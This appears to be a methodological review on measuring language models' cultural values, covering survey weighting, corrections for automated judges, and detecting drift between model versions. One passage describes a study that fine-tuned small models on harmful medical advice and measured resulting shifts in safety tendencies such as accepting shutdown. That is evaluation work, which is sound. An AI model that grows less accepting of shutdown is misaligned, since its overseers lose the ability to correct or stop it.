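This adds a third assumption, that groups resemble each other as the regression specifies. If older rural women hold a view that neither older people nor rural people generally share, the method will pull their estimate toward everyone else's. That is a serious drawback when the aim is to find out which groups a model serves badly. The method might suit a study with 150 or more members per country, but with 20 it would mostly return the overall average.

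*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adapts the method to people's ratings of language models. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do are not typical, so the paper adds a stage that estimates which conversations are likely to be rated. A community that collects members' voluntary reports of bad advice would face the same problem and could try adding a similar stage.

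### How much weight to give a survey

Suppose the researcher has also put the question about consulting both families to a random sample of 1,000 adults, and 40% agreed. In the cohort, 14 of 20 agreed. The simplest way to combine the two is to pool everyone:

(400 + 14) / (1,000 + 20) = 41%

The cohort has almost no effect. The pooled figure's margin of error of about 3 points also makes it look very reliable, even though the two sources disagree by 30 points.

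A Bayesian analysis can treat the survey as a prior, meaning what the researcher believes before seeing the cohort's answers, and give it less weight. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) describes a standard way of doing this, called a power prior. A weight of 0 ignores the older data and a weight of 1 trusts them fully. If the weight is a and the researcher assumes nothing else in advance, the combined estimate is

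(400a + 14) / (1,000a + 20)

With a weight of a, the survey counts as about 1,000a people. *From priors to performance* (2026) gives this conversion for any power prior with a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.02, the survey counts as 20 people and the estimate is (8 + 14)/40, or 55%. The same data can therefore produce an estimate of 41%, 55% or 70%, depending on the weight the researcher chooses.

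That number depends on how different the two populations are. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best weight. For a yes-or-no question, it is

1/E = 1/N + 2D

where N is the size of the survey, E is the number of people it should count as, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the surveyed population and the one the cohort comes from, using natural logarithms. If the populations are identical, D is zero and the survey counts in full. If they differ at all, there is a limit on what the survey is worth, however many people took part. The table applies the formula to the example.

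| True share in the cohort's population | Number of people the survey counts as | Combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1,000 | 41% |
| 45% | 89 | 45% |
| 51% | 20 | 55% |
| 60% | 6 | 63% |
| 70% | 2.6 | 67% |

Counting the survey as 20 people is therefore reasonable if the two populations differ by about 11 points. Reznik derived the formula for large samples, so with a cohort of 20 these figures are only a guide. A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires the true share in the cohort's population, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. If she estimates it from the cohort's answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so the survey could count as anything from 37 people to one, and the combined estimate could range from about 50% to 69%.

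Past experience is a better source for the weight. If earlier cohorts from the same community answered questions that also appeared in a national survey, the researcher can base the weight on how much their answers usually differed from the survey's, and fix it before seeing the new answers. The weight needn't be exact. Reznik shows that doubling the best weight does little harm, while using a large, incompatible survey at full weight is far worse than having no survey. He also finds that reducing the weight of the whole survey works better than picking a few of its respondents at random.

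Some methods let the data set the weight, but this only partly solves the problem of choosing one. The weight never reaches full pooling, even when the two sources agree perfectly, and a cohort of 20 provides little information about what it should be. Whatever the method, researchers should publish the estimate for several weights, including zero, and the number of people the survey counted as. If they use more than one survey, they should give that number for each, since *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) notes that sources can conflict with each other as well as with the new data.

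Giving the survey less weight allows for some difference between the populations. The estimate still depends on both sources measuring the same thing and on the cohort being a fair sample of its own community. If the cohort's members are unusual, reducing the survey's weight makes the estimate worse.

### Correcting automated ratings

Cohort members can read only a few dozen pieces of advice, while an automated judge can rate thousands. Prediction-powered inference uses the members' ratings to correct the judge's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

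estimate = λ × (judge's average on items that only the judge rated) + average of (human rating − λ × judge's rating) on items that both rated

where λ sets how much the judge counts. Suppose a model has written 1,000 pieces of advice and members have rated a random 50 of them. They found 60% acceptable, while the judge approved 78% of the same 50 and 80% of the other 950. With λ at 1, the estimate is 80% + (60% − 78%), or 62%. The judge is 18 points too lenient on the advice that both rated, so the method takes 18 points off its verdict on the rest.

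In every application in the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that skipped the correction and treated a model's predictions as real data missed the true value. But in the first version of the method, a poor judge could make the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixed this by choosing λ from the data, so that a useless judge gets a λ near zero.

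The method helps more in communities where the judge's ratings correlate more strongly with people's. With a well-chosen λ and a very large number of automated ratings, each human rating can count for up to 1/(1 − r²) human ratings used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the humans'. In the study by Ochieng and colleagues, the correlations for Luo readers were high enough that each story they scored could count for three to five scored stories without the judges. For AmaXhosa readers, the correlations were so low that 100 scored stories would count for at most 119.

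The correction also has to be made separately for each community. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) warns that even accurate automated labels can bias a comparison if their errors are related to the groups being compared. That is a risk here because the judges in the African study scored some communities' stories too high and others' too low. *Beyond Hard Labels* also found that keeping a judge's probability for each category, instead of only its top choice, can make the corrected estimates more precise.

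The method assumes that the items people rated are a random sample of all the items. Zhang and colleagues found that their GPT-4o judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, but they tested it on labeled replies they had prepared for participants. To correct the judge's scores for the 21 models, they would have needed human labels for a random sample of the models' own replies.

Most studies of culture only check the judge. For example, *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of conversations set in East and Southeast Asia, compared GPT-5 mini's scores with those of 42 raters matched by region and language. The judge was within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, and the raters were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. One point is a lot on a five-point scale, but the researchers conclude only that the judge is good enough for overall comparisons and can't replace experts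 on cultural questions. They collected three human ratings for each of 1,250 conversations, which is the kind of data the correction needs.

Prediction-powered inference treats the cohort members' ratings as the truth and estimates how similar members would rate the rest of the advice, so it can't make the cohort more representative. If all the members are under 45, the corrected figure describes only people under 45.

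### When the survey and the cohort disagree

No choice of weight makes sense if the two sources measure different things. Suppose 40% of survey respondents consider divorce justifiable, and 14 of 20 cohort members accepted a model's advice to a woman whose husband gambles. Both results could be right, because people who disapprove of divorce in general may accept it for her. Averaging the two results gives 55%, which describes neither what people think of divorce nor what they think of the advice. The same problem arises if survey respondents reported their own values and cohort members judged what their neighbors expect.

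Pooling is also wrong if the sources describe different groups and the researcher wants to know about only one. If the cohort consists of Tamil speakers and the survey covers all Sri Lankans, a combined figure would hide the difference the researcher recruited the cohort to find.

Before explaining a disagreement between the survey and the cohort, a researcher should check whether chance could have produced it. If 40% of the cohort's population agreed with a statement, the probability that 14 or more of 20 randomly chosen members would agree is less than 1%. A result like that is unlikely to be due to chance, but an unrepresentative cohort is still a likely explanation.

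The most informative next step is to put the survey's own question to the cohort, in the survey's exact wording.

| Cohort members who agree with the survey's question | Likely source of the disagreement | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 8 of 20, as in the survey | The survey and the cohort's task measure different things | Report both results and don't combine them |
| About 14 of 20 | The cohort differs from the survey's population | Compare the cohort with survey respondents of the same age, region and religion |
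| About 11 of 20 | Possibly both | Recruit more people before choosing an explanation |

Twenty answers can reveal only large differences, but the comparison is stronger because the same people answer both questions. The researcher can see which members reject divorce when answering the survey question but still accept the advice, and ask them why. Half of the members should answer the survey question first and the other half last, in case answering one question affects the answer to the other.

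If the cohort still differs from similar survey respondents, she should check when the survey was done, because opinion may have changed since the interviews. The cohort's members may also have changed their minds after discussing the subject. Or people may have told an interviewer in their home something they wouldn't tell a group of neighbors, or the reverse.

A published result can then state the disagreement directly, as in this example: "In 2018, 40% of a national sample of 1,000 adults considered divorce justifiable. In 2026, 14 of 20 volunteers from two cities accepted the model's advice to seek a divorce, including six of the 12 who did not consider divorce justifiable. Those six said that the husband's gambling had already ended the marriage." A developer can learn more from this report than from averaging the two percentages into a single estimate of 55%.

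## Tracking change across model versions

Version drift is a change in a model's measured values between releases, or over time under one model name. A developer can cause it by replacing a model with a newer one, or by changing how an existing model runs without announcing it. A published finding about an older version may then not hold for the current one.

### Other changes called drift

A model's answers can also shift within a single conversation, without any change of version. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's moral ratings moved toward the view the user had stated. Researchers comparing versions should therefore start a new conversation for every question.

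*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2022 study of GPT-3, uses "value drift" to mean a difference between the values in a text and those in the model's summary of it. For example, Australia's firearms agreement treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety, but one summary of it warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to contact their representatives. Another summary turned Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into an argument for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the originals, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording.

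This kind of drift can occur within a single version of a model. The researchers chose striking examples rather than a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how common it is. They also came across drift between versions by accident, when they noticed that the quality of GPT-3's answers had changed during their tests in 2021. OpenAI had been updating the model without documentation. Nobody can repeat the tests because that version no longer exists.

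### When the society changes instead of the model

The gap between a model and a society is the model's answer minus the society's average answer. It follows that

change in gap = change in model − change in society

Suppose people in a society rate how justifiable divorce is on the ten-point scale, and their average answer rises from 5.0 to 5.6 while a model's answer stays at 6.2. The gap halves from 1.2 to 0.6 without any change in the model.

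The two changes are easy to confuse when a new model and a new survey come out at about the same time. Suppose the developer also releases a new version of the model, which answers 6.5. The table gives all four possible gaps.

| | Older survey (5.0) | Newer survey (5.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older version (6.2) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Newer version (6.5) | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The new version is further from the society than the old one, whichever survey a researcher uses. The gap between each version and the survey of its time still shrank from 1.2 to 0.9, because the society moved 0.6 toward the model while the model moved 0.3 away. A researcher who compares only these two gaps may wrongly credit the developer for the change. To separate the two movements, she needs both versions' answers to the same questions, but she doesn't need to rerun the old version if she has kept its answers.

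This will soon be a practical problem for studies that use the WVS. Most countries have moved toward secular-rational and self-expression values, and models' default answers lean toward self-expression. If countries keep moving in that direction, replacing wave 7 with wave 8 will make many models look better aligned even if they haven't changed. Reporting each new result against both waves would prevent this mistake.

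The survey figures also have sampling error. With 1,200 respondents in each round and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the change in the society's average is about 0.12, before accounting for how interviewers choose households. Sampling error alone could easily produce a shift of 0.1 but is unlikely to produce one of 0.6.

The equation works for signed differences, such as "0.6 higher than the society", but not for distances on the cultural map, which have no direction. Researchers tracking a model should therefore publish its position on each axis as well as its distance from each country.

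The equation also applies when a prompt names the country. In that case, however, an unchanged answer may be a fault, because correct answers about a society should change as the society does, and models track such changes poorly.

### What successive releases have shown

Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 against the same survey data, so differences between the models can't come from changes in society. The table gives each model's average distance from 107 countries and territories on the cultural map.

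| Model | No country named | Country named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The last model's default answers were no closer to those of the world's countries than the first model's. GPT-3 probably did well by this measure because its answers were near the world average on the traditional-to-secular axis, which kept them from being very far from any country's. Later OpenAI models were better at answering as people from a country named in the prompt, with the largest improvement between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

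Tao and colleagues found differences between versions on the traditional-to-secular axis, but no trend. They describe GPT-4 Turbo as more traditional and GPT-4o as more secular, but their figures suggest the contrast was small. GPT-4 Turbo was 0.28 units from Switzerland and GPT-4o was 0.45, so the two models were at most 0.73 units apart.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a record of change. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before the researchers could test it with more than one of their ten prompt wordings. The researchers also published no repeat test of an unchanged model, so it's hard to tell whether a difference of 0.3 between two versions is meaningful.

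Newer models are usually better at languages, so they might be expected to align better with different cultures. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model wrote imaginary survey replies from several people on a topic. The researchers calculated the share of replies in favor of each topic and correlated those shares with WVS and EVS results.

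Gemma models with better language skills matched people's values better in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the relationship was positive in English, negative in Dutch, and too weak to distinguish from zero in Danish and Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues later added a third family, the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and its results were also inconsistent. Five of the six original models matched American values better than local ones in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

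These results are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will be better aligned. They are weaker evidence about any particular language, because the original analysis included only three models from each family. In Dutch, for example, GPT-4o improved noticeably on the earlier OpenAI models, but a line through the three points still showed a negative relationship.

The study's most useful result for tracking is that models that gave similar answers when asked about the same topic again also matched people much better. This consistency predicted alignment more strongly than language skill did. Noise in a model's answers limits how well they can correlate with a survey, so a new version that is merely steadier than the old one can score higher without any change in the values it expresses. Researchers should therefore publish each version's consistency next to its alignment score.

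Studies of moral and political values also find differences between models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that more capable models differed more from a nationally representative human sample. *“Turning right”?* (2025) gave several versions of ChatGPT an adapted Political Compass quiz more than 3,000 times and found a shift in their political values. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Naser (2026) that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models, but notes that the study doesn't state how small a change it could detect.

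Differences between model generations are also common outside research on values. *The Moving Target* compared three generations of each of four open model families on tests of truthfulness, bias and similar traits. Scores changed between generations by much more than they would have if the models had been the same. The study recommends reporting a date and exact model version with every score, which makes as much sense for cultural scores.

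### Small changes in real conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 using 309,815 user conversations instead of a questionnaire. The conversations were in 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 per model in each language. In every conversation, the user had asked for help with something subjective, such as whether to take a new job.

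The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's replies and grouped them into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical analysis reduced these labels to four axes, based on which values tended to appear together. The axes were deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution (a polished, confident result). The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a model wouldn't look warmer just because its users asked for comfort more often.

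Of the models in the study, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 come closest to being an old and a new version of the same model. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 standard deviations toward deference, while Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 toward caution, a difference of 0.33. Opus 4.6 also leaned toward brevity and Opus 4.7 toward depth, a difference of 0.31. Both differences are much larger than the 0.004 or so that random sampling alone would produce with about 100,000 conversations per model.

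The differences between versions are still small. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. A user would have trouble noticing that in one conversation, although it could matter across millions. Anthropic also describes the differences as small compared with the variation between conversations.

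Claude's replies also varied by language, leaning most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian. A new version could therefore change in some languages but not others, and an average over 20 languages might hide the change.

The study is good evidence that the values a model expresses in ordinary use can differ between versions, which questionnaires can't show. It doesn't measure cultural alignment, because it has no reference population. Greater warmth in Arabic might suit Arabic speakers or seem condescending to them, and Anthropic leaves it to future work to ask them. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so a change in how Claude discusses religion or marriage could fall almost entirely outside them.

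### How small a change a test can detect

Suppose a researcher asks two versions of a model the same set of questions about family life. The new version's average answer is 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, and each average has a standard error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42

The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 ± 0.83, or −0.03 to 1.63. This is inconclusive, because the interval includes zero.

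But the errors are probably not independent. If one wording of a question makes both versions answer a point higher, that point disappears when the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference between the versions for each wording of each question before averaging. The general formula for the standard error is

√(e₁² + e₂² − 2 × r × e₁ × e₂)

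where e₁ and e₂ are the two versions' standard errors and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.78, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.2. The interval is then 0.8 ± 0.39, or 0.41 to 1.19, which is clear evidence of a shift. The answers are the same in both analyses. Pairing helps less if the new version reacts to wording in a different way, because r will then be lower.

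Kaplan's October 2026 study shows how to work out in advance what such a test can detect. He measured safety-related tendencies, such as whether a model accepts being shut down, in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For two of his three question sets, he wrote 30 questions with six wordings each. He then trained copies of the models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice, so that he knew which versions should have changed.

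His null test compares two separate sets of answers from the same version, which should differ only by chance. He ran it on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On the questions about self-interest, the difference averaged 0.6 percentage points, and a typical difference in either direction was about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is exactly what chance predicts. A test that found "drift" in ten of the 40 would have had a faulty margin of error. (The noise-to-signal ratio doesn't answer this question, because it divides the noise by the differences between models.)

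Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change a test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the example about family life, that is 1.2 points for the unpaired comparison and 0.56 for the paired one. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. If the researcher reached a paired standard error of 0.2 with 50 questions, she would need 200 to detect a shift of 0.28 reliably.

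Six wordings of one question don't count as six questions, just as repeated runs don't. Better scoring wouldn't have helped Kaplan much, because the model that classified the answers accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in his comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers.

Evaluators who find no change should state how large a change their test could have missed. For example, if the measured shift were 0.1 with a paired standard error of 0.2, the 90% interval would run from −0.23 to 0.43. They could then conclude that any change is probably smaller than 0.43, and readers could decide whether that is small enough.

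The study also shows that a model's settings can affect test results. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen on advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the first copy's share of acceptable answers on self-interest was 1.2 points lower than the second's, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it was 30.4 points lower. A researcher who tested only with reasoning on would have missed this difference. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, and nobody has shown that cultural values behave the same way, but testing both settings takes little extra effort.

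### Changes under one model name

Even a precise model name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026) tested this with an investment task. Models read a startup pitch in which only the founder's name and university varied, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini tested one of the models, GPT-4.1, under its dated identifier, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later with identical prompts. A third test followed five weeks later to measure how much the results varied over a short period.

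The table gives the difference in average investment for some of the comparisons, in standard deviations. A positive number means the model invested more in the first group.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite university over ordinary one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university over American one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
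| Woman over man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The preference for French names disappeared within a year, and the preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth. The preference for women changed no more in a year than in five weeks, so the one-year change could be noise.

The evidence for a change is fairly good but not overwhelming. Each test had 5,400 calls to the model but only 36 founder names. When Facchini treated the names as the independent units, the nine effects he measured had changed as a group (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2025 records don't include the version label that the provider returns with each answer. Even with that label, outputs alone can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or quietly replaced it. Facchini calls only the first case "version drift" and calls a replacement "product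 drift". Since an outsider often can't tell which has happened, using "version drift" for both is more practical for research on values.

The other models show why one repeat test may not be enough. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's changed in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks, but it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single test. Facchini interprets this as instability rather than drift. A null test run on one afternoon would miss variation between days, so researchers should repeat it after a day and again after a few weeks.

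Three of the four models from the 2025 test were no longer available in the same way a year later. The models favored elite universities in all sixteen tests, so the general finding held, but the size and form of the preference changed. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave founders from those universities more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. A cultural lean could similarly persist but shift, for example, from questions about religion to questions about family, and a single overall score might not show the shift.

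Standardized scores can make a model's preference appear to strengthen when it hasn't. Between the old Mistral model and its successor, the preference for elite universities rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the difference in euros fell slightly, from 24,084 to 19,691. The score rose because the new model's investments varied much less, so Facchini was dividing by a smaller number. Researchers who standardize survey answers should use the variation among people in one fixed survey wave, so that a model whose answers vary less doesn't appear to have stronger values.

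### What to keep fixed

Researchers who want to track how a model changes need to plan before the first test, because they may not be able to run the old version again. Facchini found that providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. The table lists what to save and what to keep the same.

| What to keep | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| Questions, wordings, translations and order of options | A change in the prompt looks like a change in values |
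| Dated model identifier, returned version label, temperature and reasoning setting | Nobody can tell which model gave the answers |
| Survey wave, weights and formulas for the map | Every model moves when the map does |
| Rules or judge model for scoring free text | A stricter judge makes the new version look different |
| Every raw answer, including refusals | No one can rescore the old version |

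If the judge model is no longer available, the researcher can have a new judge score both the old and new answers. Kaplan points out that a judge's errors largely cancel if it makes the same ones for both versions. They don't cancel if the judge can't detect the change, which is a real possibility for cultures that judge models represent poorly.

Asking each version the same questions is necessary but not always enough, because two versions can react differently to the same answer format. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, tended to say no to both. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, it scored −0.91, while Sonnet 5 scored 0.07 or 0.12, depending on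 its settings.

Suppose both models are evenly divided on a dilemma. With biases of this size, Sonnet 4.5 would say yes to "do you approve?" about 5% of the time and Sonnet 5 more than half the time. A researcher who asked only that question would report a large change in values when only the response to the format had changed. Asking the question in both directions and averaging the answers removes most of this error, though Huang found that some newer models still have a preference for approving that this method doesn't reveal. Ratings on a scale were much less affected by the form of the question, so the WVS's ten-point items are probably safer for tracking change than its two-option items, such as the one on trust.

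With the materials fixed, the researcher runs the old version at least twice to measure how much its results vary between runs, and decides how large a change would matter. When the new version comes out, she runs both on the same day if the old one is still available, and compares their answers question by question. It also helps to include an open model stored on her own computer. If that model's score changes too, the cause is probably her software or her judge.

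Evaluators should choose the main comparison between model versions in advance. If they test 200 questions separately at the usual 5% level, the answers to about ten will seem to have changed even if none have.

### Bringing the same cohort back

Survey questions can show that a model's answers changed, but not whether its advice became better or worse for a community. To find out, a researcher can ask the same cohort to judge both versions. She saves the old version's replies to a set of realistic requests, collects the new version's replies to the same requests, and shows members each pair in random order without saying which version wrote which reply.

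Showing the replies side by side makes the task easier. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Feedback Forensics* that choosing the friendlier of two replies can be simpler than giving each a friendliness score that stays consistent across many replies. Scores on a fixed scale are still useful, because members might prefer the new reply but find both unacceptable.

Members need to rate the old replies again because their judgments change too. Suppose 20 members gave a model's advice an average of 60 out of 100 in 2026. A year later, they give the new version's advice an average of 70. They also rate the saved advice from 2026 again, without knowing its age, and now give it 66. Only four points of the 10-point rise come from the model. The other six come from a change in the members, who may have become used to the way chatbots write.

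A group of twenty people can detect only a fairly consistent overall preference for one version. If members chose between the old and new versions at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4% of the time.

Members may also guess which version is newer from its style. In an example from Findeis and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered a simple question briefly, while models from Anthropic and Mistral used more bold text and emojis. Their analysis of general chatbot ratings found that people tended to favor longer replies with more structure. A cohort could therefore prefer a new version for its layout but appear to approve of its values. Removing the formatting before members see the replies would help, as would asking separately which reply is clearer and which fits the community better. The researcher can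 also slip in a few pairs in which both replies come from the same version, as a null test of the raters.

Some panel members will drop out between rounds, and those who found the model's advice most offensive may be the most likely to leave. The comparison should use only people who took part in both rounds, with a note on how those who left had answered. Adding a few new members each round and comparing their judgments with those of returning members would show whether experience has changed how the returning members judge.

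Neither the community assessments by Ochieng, Yao, Hamna, Bergman, Qadri and their colleagues nor the studies of successive model versions brought the same people back to judge a later version. A study that does this may not exist yet. Samiksha, the Indian project on health questions, may be well placed to try it, since Hamna and colleagues already plan further rounds with the same organizations. They would need to invite the same raters and show them the first round's replies again next to the new ones.
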